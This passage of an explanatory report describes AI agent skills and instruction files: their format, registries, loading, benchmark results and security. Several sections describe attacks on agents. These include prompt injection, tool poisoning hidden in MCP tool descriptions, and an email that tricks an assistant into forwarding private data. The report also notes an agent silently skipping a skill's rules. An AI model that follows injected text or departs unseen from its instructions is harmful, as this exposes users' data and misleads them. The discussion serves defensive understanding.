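# AI agents that follow downloaded instruction files: how they work, what they take on trust and how fast they have spread

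## What instruction files, skills and agents are

An instruction file is a text file written for an AI agent to read and follow. Most are in markdown, a plain-text format that uses a few typed symbols to mark headings, lists and code. The best-known kind is the agent skill, a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary language how to do one sort of task, such as filling in a PDF form or building a financial model. Since late 2025, companies and individual developers have published skills in public registries, and a user can often add one to an agent with a single command. The text of a skill, which may come from a stranger, is enough to change what the agent does without anyone reprogramming it.

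### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The text it works from at any moment must fit in its context window, which has a fixed limit measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model on its own cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window, where the model uses it to choose the next action.

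Suppose a developer starts Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in the folder of a web shop and asks it to fix a price test that has been failing since yesterday. The program that receives this request, called the harness, combines it with Anthropic's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools to form the first text the model receives. A tool is a function that the harness lets the model call, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a typed command to the operating system).

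The model replies with a call to the shell tool to run the tests. The harness checks its permission settings, asks the developer for approval if the settings require it, runs the tests and adds the output to the context window. The output includes an error message that names a file. The model calls a tool to read that file, finds a rounding mistake, and makes further calls to correct it and rerun the tests. Once the tests pass, the model writes a short answer without a tool call, and the loop ends. The harness carries out every tool call, so the model never accesses the disk directly. OpenAI's Codex works the same way, as does OpenClaw, a personal assistant discussed below.

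Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) divides the setup slightly differently, into a loop that chooses the next step, a runtime with files and code execution, a library of skills, and MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent more tools. The harness in the example covers the runtime and the software that keeps the loop running.

The system prompt, the request, the test output and the source file all reach the model as text in the same context window. Prompt injection is text from a third party that makes a model act against the wishes of its user or deployer. It can be in anything the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. This definition is hard to apply to skills, because a user who installs one wants the agent to follow a third party's text.

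### Project files and skills

Instruction files come in two main kinds. The first, the project file, belongs to one software project, and the agent reads it in every session, whatever the task. The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, and Claude Code uses its own, CLAUDE.md. The AGENTS.md website compares the format to a README, the file that introduces a project to human readers. A typical project file lists the commands that install and test the software, style rules (such as single quotes and no semicolons) and the checks to run before proposing a change.

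An AGENTS.md file has no required fields. In a large project each subfolder can have its own, and the one nearest to the code takes precedence. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of them when the AGENTS.md guide was written. An explicit request from the user overrides them all. An agent that finds test commands in the file will try to run them without being asked. Anyone who copies another person's project also copies its AGENTS.md.

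A skill covers a task instead of a project, and its author usually intends it to be used elsewhere. The agent keeps only the name and description of each installed skill in its context and reads the rest when a task calls for it, so one agent can have hundreds installed. Anthropic's examples range from a skill of about 100 lines for writing status reports to a pipeline of more than 2,500 lines for analysing RNA sequences. Many authors are not programmers, and product managers and analysts also write skills to record how their teams do things.

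A small, complete SKILL.md could look like this:

```markdown
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Turns rough notes into a one-page summary. Use when the user asks for minutes.
license: MIT
---
# Meeting notes
1. Read the notes file that the user names.
2. Put decisions first, then open tasks with an owner for each.
3. If a task has no owner, write "owner unknown". Do not guess.
4. Follow the layout in assets/template.md.
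5. Save the result as summary.md next to the notes.
```

The part between the two rows of hyphens is the frontmatter, a header in YAML, which is a simple notation for named values. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the format's official definition, requires two fields, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, which must be lower-case letters, digits or single hyphens, and it has to match the name of the folder. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The "when" matters because the agent has little other information when it picks a skill. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description.

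The licence line is optional, as are three fields that the sample leaves out. The "compatibility" field notes what software or network access the skill needs. The "allowed-tools" field lists tools that count as approved in advance; it is experimental, and harnesses differ in how far they support it. The "metadata" field holds anything else, such as a version number or the author's name, which is free text. The format has no field for a signature or any other proof of origin.

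The body follows the header and holds the instructions, which authors may write in any form. Agent Skills recommends including numbered steps, examples of inputs and outputs, and notes on common edge cases, such as step 3 in the sample. It also recommends keeping the file under 500 lines. Longer material, such as the template in step 4, goes into other files in the folder. By convention, the "assets" subfolder holds templates, images and data, "references" holds further documentation, and "scripts" holds code that the agent can run.

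A skill can contain scripts as well as text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files with a SKILL.md, two further documents and a Python script that extracts every field from a form. Claude, Anthropic's model, can run that script without first reading it into the context window. Both the model and a user who has looked through SKILL.md may therefore not have seen everything the skill can do. The maintainers of the format supply a program, skills-ref, which checks that the header is valid and the name follows the rules but does not assess the instructions or the code.

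### Where the format came from

People wrote text for models before skills existed. In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect plugins to ChatGPT, and each plugin came with a short description, written for the model, of what the service did and when to call it. Code editors with built-in assistants, such as Cursor, later let developers keep rules files, which held standing notes on how the assistant should write code for a project. These files were usually specific to one product.

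AGENTS.md was an attempt at a common format. According to OpenAI (2025), it arose because Codex needed a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and tests. The company released the format in August 2025 and counted more than 60,000 open-source projects using it by December. Competing products such as Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot had also adopted it. On 9 December OpenAI gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body it set up with Anthropic and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

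Anthropic launched skills on 16 October 2025, at first only for its own products. The software developer Simon Willison, who had reverse engineered the feature and written about it the Friday before, covered the launch that morning in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers published thousands of skills on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks and wrote loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, none of which are Anthropic products.

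Anthropic published the open standard on 18 December 2025, two months after the launch, in its announcement *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*. Some papers confuse the two events and date the standard to October as well.

A day later, Willison (2025) wrote in *Agent Skills* that the whole standard could be read in a few minutes and was "quite heavily under-specified", citing the vague "metadata" and "allowed-tools" fields. The short, loose specification probably helped the format spread, since a harness that can already read files and run commands needs little new code to support skills. The format's homepage then listed seven adopters, including Cursor, GitHub and Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. OpenAI was not among them, but by 20 December it had added skills to the Codex documentation.

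In April 2026 Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products. Most were coding agents, but the list also included data-analysis assistants from Databricks and Snowflake and a healthcare billing platform. By 22 October 2026 Anthropic counted more than 70 agent platforms that supported skills, now including ChatGPT. The two figures may have been counted differently, so they do not show that support doubled in six months, and they don't measure how many users install skills. They are enough to show that a skill written for one agent will now load in most of the widely used ones.

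On that October day Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a move Willison had guessed at ten months earlier. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain it as individuals. One of the two lead maintainers, Mahesh Murag, co-wrote the original launch post. Angie Jones writes in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's own account, that a steering committee drawn from several companies will guide the project.

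KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that the specification still had no version number at the handover. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases, a formal procedure for changes, and security guidelines. A separate group has begun work on a format, outside the foundation's control, for packaging skills together with MCP servers. Harald Kirschner presents it in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026).

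The donation included the name, the logo, the GitHub organisation and the web domain. It did not include the registries where people find skills, because other parties run them.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and skills.sh

OpenClaw did much to bring skills to people outside software teams. It is a free, open-source harness that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published on 24 November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and connects to an outside model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. A coding agent mostly works inside one project folder, but an OpenClaw agent may have access to its owner's email, calendar and chat accounts, and much of its usefulness depends on that access.

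The project has changed its name several times, which can confuse readers of older literature. It began as Warelay, then became Clawdis and, on 2 January 2026, Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that this name infringed its trademark, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. Interest grew quickly during those weeks, and by 2 March the project had 247,000 stars (roughly, user bookmarks) on GitHub. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the software. The foundation, which has no part in the Agent Skills standard, released version 2.0 of the software on 30 August 2026.

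OpenClaw skills use the same kind of folder as Claude Code skills, with a SKILL.md file inside. Some skills come with the program. Users can install others for all their agents or place them in a single workspace, and a workspace skill takes precedence over the rest. The OpenClaw project runs a public registry, ClawHub, where outside authors publish skills and users search for and install them.

The other main registry is skills.sh, run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* describes it as "a directory and leaderboard for skill packages". Visitors can browse by category or popularity, and the site tracks installs. Vercel also released a small command-line program with it that fetches a skill and installs it for whichever agent the user has. The post names 17 agents for which people had already used the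 program. One is "clawdbot", which suggests that the post dates from around January 2026. Unlike ClawHub, which was built around a single harness, skills.sh has served many from the start, so a skill on its leaderboard can end up in a programmer's Codex or in a personal assistant with access to someone's email.

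## How a downloaded file becomes action

A downloaded skill leads to action only when its text reaches the model's context window and the model responds with tool calls that the harness carries out. The user, the harness and the model each make some of the decisions in this process, and any of those decisions can keep the skill from being used. As an example, suppose that someone wants to use the meeting-notes skill from the previous section with OpenClaw, and that its author has published it on ClawHub.

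### Installation

The user makes the first decision by typing an install command. OpenClaw then copies the skill's folder from ClawHub into the active workspace, the directory that belongs to one agent. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, the command only downloads the folder, and the agent picks up the new skill in its next session. If the skill depends on other software, a separate part of OpenClaw can install it.

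Some skills arrive without an install command. A project copied from GitHub may contain a skills folder, and the harness finds it when the user opens the project. Agent Skills' *Adding skills support*, a guide for people who build harnesses, suggests loading these skills only if the user has marked the project as trusted. The guide also describes a shared folder, `.agents/skills`, that many harnesses search. Some search Claude Code's own folder as well. A user who installs a skill for one agent may therefore add it to several.

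Skills can also be on the disk without the agent having access to them. OpenClaw searches the shared folder but not the one where Codex keeps personal skills, so a user who moves from Codex has to copy those skills across with a migration command before OpenClaw can use them.

### When two skills have the same name

At the start of a session the harness searches its folders and may find two skills with one name. It applies a fixed rule, and the model receives only the winner. OpenClaw's order of precedence has six levels:

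| Rank | Source | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workspace skills | Skills for one agent, including downloads from ClawHub |
| 2 | Project agent skills | The `.agents/skills` folder inside the workspace |
| 3 | Personal agent skills | The user's own `.agents/skills` folder, open to every agent on the machine |
| 4 | Managed skills | OpenClaw's own folder, meant for local changes to bundled skills |
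| 5 | Bundled skills | Skills that come with the program |
| 6 | Extra folders | Other folders named in the settings, and skills that come with plugins |

The order makes sense for a developer who wants a project's rules to override general ones, and Agent Skills reports that existing harnesses all let project skills override a user's personal skills. But the install command puts ClawHub skills in the workspace, so a downloaded skill also overrides a bundled skill of the same name. The guide recommends logging a warning when this happens, but users will see it only if they read the log.

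Names are a poor guide to what a skill contains. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) analysed 40,285 listings on skills.sh and found that 46.3% shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and special characters. Someone who asks a colleague for "the code-review skill" could easily install a different one from the one the colleague meant.

### What the harness tells the model

Next, the harness reads the header of each remaining skill and drops those that the agent cannot or may not use. The header of an OpenClaw skill can list a required operating system, program, setting or access key, and OpenClaw leaves the skill out if a requirement is not met. The user can also switch a skill off or give each agent a list of permitted skills. An agent without such a list may use every skill that remains.

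Some mistakes in a skill's header prevent it from loading. Agent Skills advises harnesses to warn about a skill whose name breaks the rules but still load it, and to skip any skill that has no description. A skipped skill leaves no trace in the context, so the model cannot report that it is missing.

The harness then gives the model the names and descriptions of the remaining skills. Anthropic puts them in Claude's system prompt. OpenClaw does the same with a compact list, which it fixes at the start of the session. But by default it also watches the skill folders for changes, so an edit to a SKILL.md file can reach the agent on its next turn.

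Loading a skill in stages like this is called progressive disclosure. The harness loads the skill's name and description at the start, and the Agent Skills specification allows about 100 tokens for them. It loads the instructions when a task calls for them, and the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens for these. Scripts, references and templates stay on disk until the agent needs them.

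### The cost in tokens

At 100 tokens each, the names and descriptions of forty skills use 4,000 tokens. Ling and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md file on skills.sh had 1,414 tokens in February 2026. Loading forty files of that length would use 40 × 1,414 = 56,560 tokens. Loading the list and one full file uses 4,000 + 1,414 = 5,414 tokens, less than a tenth as many.

Using the median length understates the saving a little, because a few very long files push up the total. At the mean length of 1,895 tokens, forty files come to 75,800 tokens, while the list plus one file comes to 5,895, about 8% as many. About one file in twenty exceeds the 5,000 tokens that the specification recommends. The longest has 116,239 tokens, twice as many as forty median files together, and progressive disclosure does not help once the model opens a file like that.

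Other estimates are lower. Anthropic put a full SKILL.md at about 500 tokens, roughly a third of the measured median. In *SkillsBench*, the benchmark discussed below, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a median of about 1,200 tokens from the sizes of some 767,000 files.

The figure of 100 tokens for a name and description also varies, since authors decide how much to write. OpenClaw publishes a formula for the length of its list in characters:

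```text
total = 195 + the sum, over all skills, of
        (97 + length of name + length of description + length of file path)
```

The meeting-notes skill has a 13-character name and a 78-character description. With a 50-character file path, its entry comes to 238 characters, or about 60 tokens at four characters per token. An entry with the longest permitted name and description would come to 1,235 characters, or about 309 tokens. Forty entries of that length would take up about 12,400 tokens before the agent opened any of the skills.

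### How the model picks a skill

The user now writes, "Can you turn my notes from yesterday's call into minutes?" The model has this request and the list of skills in its context. Most harnesses do no keyword matching and let the model choose a skill, so the choice depends heavily on how the description is worded.

According to Agent Skills' guide *Optimizing skill descriptions*, the model never opens a skill if its description is too vague or narrow, and opens it for the wrong tasks if the description is too broad. In the guide's example, the model should not open a skill for analysing CSV files (tables stored as plain text) when the user wants to update formulas in an Excel budget, even though both tasks involve spreadsheets.

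An agent may not read a skill even if the skill has a good description. Agents tend to consult a skill only when a task needs more than they can manage alone, so a simple request to read a PDF may not trigger a PDF skill. An agent could skip the meeting-notes skill for the same reason, since a model can write good minutes without help. The model may then guess the owner of a task, which step 3 of the skill forbids, and the user couldn't tell from the minutes that the agent had never read the skill.

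The choice also varies from run to run. The Agent Skills guide therefore recommends that authors test a description on about 20 requests, roughly half of which should trigger the skill, and run each one three times. A request that should trigger the skill passes if it does so in more than half of its runs. The guide also tells authors to err on the side of being "pushy" and to list the situations in which the skill applies. This advice is sensible for a single skill, but if all forty installed skills follow it, the list grows longer and the descriptions overlap more.

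Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* says that precise descriptions become critical as the number of skills grows. The company built a tool that tests a description against sample requests and suggests edits. Anthropic tried the tool on six of its own public skills for creating documents, and triggering improved in five.

The user can avoid the problem by naming the skill, usually with a command such as `/meeting-notes`. The harness then inserts the instructions itself. Authors can also restrict a skill to this kind of use, which keeps it out of the model's list. OpenClaw also lets a skill send the command straight to a tool, so the model takes no part in the decision.

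### From instructions to tool calls

Once the model has picked a skill, it requests the full text. In some harnesses it reads SKILL.md with the ordinary file-reading tool. Others, including Claude Code, provide a special tool for opening skills, which lets the harness ask the user for consent, list the other files in the folder, and remove the header before the model receives the text. According to Agent Skills, most harnesses with such a tool remove the header. The model then misses anything useful the author put there, such as a note in the "compatibility" field that the skill needs network access.

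The text arrives in the context window, and the model decides how to act on it. For the meeting notes, it calls one tool to read the user's file and another to open the template in the assets folder. It then writes the summary and makes a final call to save it as summary.md. As with any tool call, the harness may ask the user for permission first. Agent Skills recommends letting the model read anything in a skill's folder without asking, because otherwise every template and reference document triggers a permission prompt.

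If the skill includes a script, the model writes the command to start it and the harness runs the command. The script can fail even when the harness has checked the skill's requirements. OpenClaw looks for the necessary programs on the user's computer, but an agent that runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with its own files and software) needs them inside the sandbox too, so a skill can appear in the list and still fail at its first script.

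When the context window fills up during a long session, many harnesses shorten or summarise older messages, which may include the skill's instructions. The agent then carries on without those instructions, and no error appears. Agent Skills advises harness builders to exempt skill text from this pruning.

### Do skills improve the results?

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to answer this, with 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Each task comes with fixed data, a small set of skills and a script that marks the result pass or fail. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find it by the process described above. The team tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in all.

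With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table below shows nine of them, with the normalised gain (g) and the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the task's skills.

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | g | Opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | 92.0% |
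| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% | 68.2% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% | 90.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% | 54.0% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% | 76.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% | 70.5% |
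| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% | 46.4% |

Normalised gain is the share of the remaining failures that skills turn into passes:

```text
g = (pass rate with skills - pass rate without) / (1 - pass rate without)
```

GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, passed 51.5% of the time without skills, which left 48.5 points to gain. With skills it gained 15.8 of those points, so its g, the share of the possible gain it achieved, is 15.8 / 48.5 = 32.6%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more, 16.8 points, but of a possible 81.9, so its g is only 20.5%. The average g over all 18 combinations is 25.5%.

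The smallest gain, Flash Lite's, may be due to chance. With 261 runs in each condition, the margin of error on its pass rates is between four and five points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the three attempts at each task are not independent. The average gain of 16.6 points is much too large to be due to chance.

The harness clearly affects how well a model uses skills. Opus 4.7 did about equally well in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but with them it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. It opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code, so opening them more often cannot explain the higher score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, opened skills far more often in Google's own Gemini CLI (90.4% of runs) than in OpenHands (54.0%).

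Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, since many runs fail after the agent has opened one. The counts support this for the strongest combinations, but averaged over all 18, agents opened none of the skills the team had supplied for the task in about 27% of runs. The choice is harder for a model when a user has forty skills for unrelated purposes.

### Where skills help and where they get in the way

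The largest gains came on tasks where success depended on a specific procedure. In one task, agents had to use river-flow data from the US Geological Survey to find the stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the survey's standard method and the functions that implement it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. On a task about hedge funds' regulatory filings, no agent passed without a skill, but 68.5% of runs passed with one that explained how to find and compare the filings.

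Skills added an average of 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, probably because models have already learned a good deal about programming. More than half of the listings that Ling and colleagues classified on skills.sh were for software engineering, so most of those skills were written for a field in which skills add relatively little.

The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the losses were small. The largest was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance on a single task. According to the team's reading of the logs, the skill sometimes led the agent into a heavy optimisation procedure where a simple method would have done. In other runs it displaced a better approach that the model would have taken by itself, or required a tool that the agent could not debug. Li and colleagues suggest that skill authors state when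 a skill does not apply and include a simpler fallback.

Shorter sets of instructions were associated with larger gains. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because nobody tested the same task with both a short and a long skill. Tasks that need long documentation may simply be harder to help with.

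Skills also changed the cost of a run, sometimes by far more than their length would suggest. Their instructions take up a few thousand tokens, while runs often use more than a million. With skills, the cost per run for Opus 4.7 fell from $10.99 to $6.37 in OpenHands, presumably because the agent wasted fewer steps, but rose from $5.21 to $6.74 in Claude Code.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

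Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could write its own instructions, using three combinations. In a first session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills for it with the help of Anthropic's skill-creator. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

All three agents scored lower than they did with no skills. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell by 8.1 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11.3, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11.5. The skills from the main test had raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

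Some of the generated skills were wrong. One skill, for a task about a 3D scan, wrongly listed the coordinates as being in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second agent ran the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. In Claude Code, writing the skills could also leave little of a run for the task itself.

These causes do not fully explain the 11-point drop in the pass rate. In 10 of 12 runs that the team examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never mentioned the generated skills. An unread skill should leave the pass rate unchanged, and the few missing runs could explain about three points at most. The experiment is good evidence that this particular set-up fails, but weaker evidence about the quality of the skills that models write.

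### How far the results reach

SkillsBench used skills that were much better than average. It scored skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, while those in the benchmark averaged 10.1. The benchmark's skills were chosen from the top quarter to keep poor writing from obscuring the effect.

The choice of tasks pushes the result in the same direction. Contributors submitted 400 tasks and the team kept 87. Its rules required a task to be significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. A benchmark built this way can compare models and harnesses and show that good skills help on suitable tasks, but it cannot measure the effect of installing an average public skill for an average task. The gain there is probably smaller than 16.6 points, but these figures do not show its size.

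The team tried to keep answers out of the skills. Contributors had to write each skill for a whole class of problems, and automated checks looked for file names, constants and expected outputs from the tasks. Even so, some of the most successful skills specified a file format or a property of the result that the marking script tested, so part of the gain may come from telling agents what the script checked. The study also lacks a control in which agents receive irrelevant text of the same length, so it cannot separate the value of the instructions from the effect of a longer context.

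SkillsBench did not test AGENTS.md files, and its figures do not apply to them. The agent reads a project file in every session, so it cannot overlook the file as it can a skill. The file also takes up context every time, even when it is irrelevant to the task. An AGENTS.md of 1,414 tokens uses as much as fourteen entries in the skill list. If the pattern from SkillsBench holds, such a file should help most when it supplies what the agent could not work out from the code, such as an unusual test command, and least when it repeats general advice. A test of this would, like SkillsBench, run identical tasks with and without the file, all in one project, and record token use as well as the pass rate.

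## How this differs from an agent with a fixed toolset

An agent has a fixed toolset when the people who deploy it choose all its tools and standing instructions before use, and nobody outside can add to them. An agent that downloads skills may have the same model and tools and still behave differently from one week to the next. This matters most to anyone who must decide in advance whether an agent is safe to use.

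### Tools, the deployer's instructions and downloaded instructions

Let T be the agent's tools, including the permissions that limit them, such as which folders and network addresses they can reach. Let P be the deployer's own instructions, mainly the system prompt. The deployer chooses both and can test them together, for example by running the agent on 500 sample requests, counting the failures and rewriting P until there are few enough. Anthropic's guidance on testing likewise describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and the harness working together.

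A download adds a third part, I, the instructions of an outside author:

```text
what the deployer tested:      model + T + P
what runs after the download:  model + T + P + I
```

The old test results may still be roughly right, but the deployer cannot know that without testing again. On SkillsBench's flood-risk task, adding a skill turned near-certain failure into success in most runs, even though the model, harness and tools stayed the same. A careless or harmful skill could presumably change behaviour just as much. Testing every possible set of skills is impractical, since forty optional skills can form 2^40 sets, or about 1.1 trillion.

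Testing an agent shows how often it went wrong on the requests someone tried, whereas the toolset T rules out some actions altogether. The harness cannot run a function it does not have, whatever text is in the context window. This limit still holds after the agent downloads an instruction file, but it is useful only if T is narrow.

In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the same idea with sets. They write A for all the actions available to an agent and D for the actions a skill declares in its description and header. The specification does not require D to be complete, or require harnesses to restrict a skill to the actions in D. A skill can therefore direct the agent to take any action in A, including those missing from D. A is small enough to list if T consists of three narrow functions. If T includes a shell and network access, A covers most of what the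 user could do at the keyboard, and I determines most of what happens.

### An invoice agent built both ways

Suppose a company wants an agent to find mistakes in its suppliers' invoices. The first version has three functions. One reads the invoice with a given number, another looks up a supplier in the company's database, and the third saves a draft email addressed to the contact in the supplier's record. An employee reads each draft and decides whether to send it.

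Hidden text in an invoice could trick the model into writing a draft that makes a false claim or quotes another vendor's prices, and an employee could send that draft by mistake. But the agent cannot pay anyone, delete a file or send an email itself. The same limits would apply if the company added a downloaded skill. The skill could improve or worsen the wording of the drafts, but its scripts would never run because the agent has no function that runs scripts.

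OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes a similar case. A personal assistant summarises its owner's email through a plugin that can also send messages, and an incoming email tricks the assistant into forwarding private information. The suggested remedies, which work even if the model fails to detect the attack, are to use a plugin that can only read email, limit the account permission to reading, or require a person to press "send".

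The entry also advises against open-ended tools. An application that needs to write a file should have a function that only writes files, since a shell would also let it run any other command. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives makers of phone apps the same advice. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency is third on the 2026 list, and prompt injection is first.

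The second version is a general agent with a shell, network access and an "invoice" skill from a public registry. The skill contains instructions to extract the figures with a script, find the vendor in a spreadsheet and write to the contact. This agent has even fewer tools than the first, but its shell can start any program on the computer with the user's rights. The skill's text and the model's reading of it determine which files the agent opens and which servers it contacts.

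The general agent is also more useful. If a vendor sends its invoices in a new layout, it can write a new script or search old emails for the missing details, whereas the agent with fixed tools fails until a programmer changes one of its functions. People accept the wider T because they cannot list in advance everything they will want the agent to do.

The table shows what a reviewer could find out about each version before anyone uses it.

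| Question | Three functions | Shell and downloaded skill |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | Three kinds of action, whose effects are visible in the functions' code | Anything that the user's account and the harness's permissions allow |
| Can invoice data leave the company, other than to the model's provider? | Only if an employee sends a draft | Yes, through any program with network access, unless the harness blocks it |
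| What code will run? | The deployer's functions | The skill's scripts, any software they fetch, and commands the model writes during the task |
| Who wrote the instructions? | The deployer | The deployer and the skill's author |
| How often are the emails wrong? | Sample invoices give an estimate | Sample invoices give an estimate for this version of the skill and the other skills now installed |

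Most skills are short, and a reviewer who reads one will catch a crude attack and many careless instructions. It is much harder to establish that a skill is safe. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that checking whether the instructions stay within the skill's purpose requires a precise statement of that purpose, and that the description is too vague to serve as one. The same instructions can also lead to different actions depending on what the user asks for.

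Skill authors hardly ever use the header to declare, in a form that software can check, the privileged actions their skills call for. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 64,324 readable ClawHub skills for signs of twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords, and found them in 85.06% of the skills. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from declarations in the header. The rest came from crude text patterns, which can count a web address as a sign of network access, so the matches are weak evidence of what the skills do when they run.

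The "allowed-tools" field could in principle fill this gap, but Li, Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read it, although Claude Code applies it when authorising tool calls. The field also lists only tools approved in advance, so a harness can follow it by skipping permission prompts for those tools without forbidding any others.

### Packages, browser extensions and MCP servers

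Programmers have relied on strangers' code for decades. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, distributes packages that other programs build on, and browsers and code editors have long had extensions by outside authors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a study from January 2026, compare these with MCP servers and skills:

| | Browser extensions | Editor plugins | npm packages | MCP servers | Agent skills |
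|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | In a sandbox | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Loads during use | Yes | No, at installation | No, at installation | Yes | Yes |
| Vetting | Moderate | Moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | None | Low | None | Varies | High |
| Open to attack | Web pages, network | Files, network | Build process | Files, network, model | Files, network, model |

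The comparison is a useful introduction because it shows that skills combine unreviewed code with a model that acts on its own. But several of the entries describe the harness, the program around the extension. A skill has "full" code execution only if its harness provides a way to run code. Autonomy also depends on the harness. An agent that uses an MCP server and a skill in the same task is equally autonomous with both, so "varies" and "high" do not mark a difference between the two formats.

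The entry for npm is too narrow, because a harmful package can act both while a developer builds a program and later, inside the finished program and with that program's rights. The paper's sample SKILL.md could also mislead readers. Its "permissions" field lists file reading and shell commands, much as a browser extension lists the permissions it needs, but the Agent Skills specification has no such field.

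The table also doesn't show how each kind of extension leads to action. A package contains functions, and a programmer writes the code that determines when they are called. A reviewer can trace those calls, though the work is slow and a clever programmer can hide things. A skill is mainly ordinary prose, which a model interprets anew each time it uses the skill. Xiong and Zhang draw this contrast, noting that a skill may contain little or no executable code and still affect the host computer.

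MCP servers fall between packages and skills. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 to reduce the number of separate connectors that developers had to write. Ten applications that each need to reach twenty services could require 200 connectors, whereas with a shared protocol each application and each service needs to support it only once, which makes 30 pieces of work. A server gives the agent a list of functions, and each entry looks roughly like this:

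```json
{
  "name": "look_up_vendor",
  "description": "Returns the address and payment terms of one vendor.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "vendor_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["vendor_id"]
  }
}
```

A tool's name and input schema add to T in a way that software can check. The harness can refuse a call that lacks a vendor number or names a function that is not on the list. The description is prose that the model reads when it chooses a tool, so it adds a little to I. An author can hide instructions in the description, which is called tool poisoning. Liu and colleagues cite an early study that found it in 5.5% of MCP servers.

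The declaration also leaves out what the server does to produce an answer, covering only what the agent may ask of it. For example, a vendor lookup that runs on the user's computer has the user's permissions and could read unrelated files. The server's answer enters the agent's context window as text, like any other tool result.

ChatGPT's plugins were stricter than MCP. Li, Wu and colleagues use them as a baseline because a plugin's manifest listed every operation, and the model could not reach anything else. The code ran on the provider's servers, and plugins were reviewed before they appeared in the store. But developers had to write a formal description of their service and keep a server running, and they could not use the format to explain a long procedure. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. Later formats were each easier to write for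 but left reviewers less to check.

Their comparison also avoids a weakness of the earlier table, because it separates what a standard fixes from what varies by harness. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude, but by default runs with the user's full rights in Claude Code. Whether skills can read every file on a computer therefore depends on the installation. The format itself has no binding list of actions, and this is true in every installation.

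### When two acceptable skills combine

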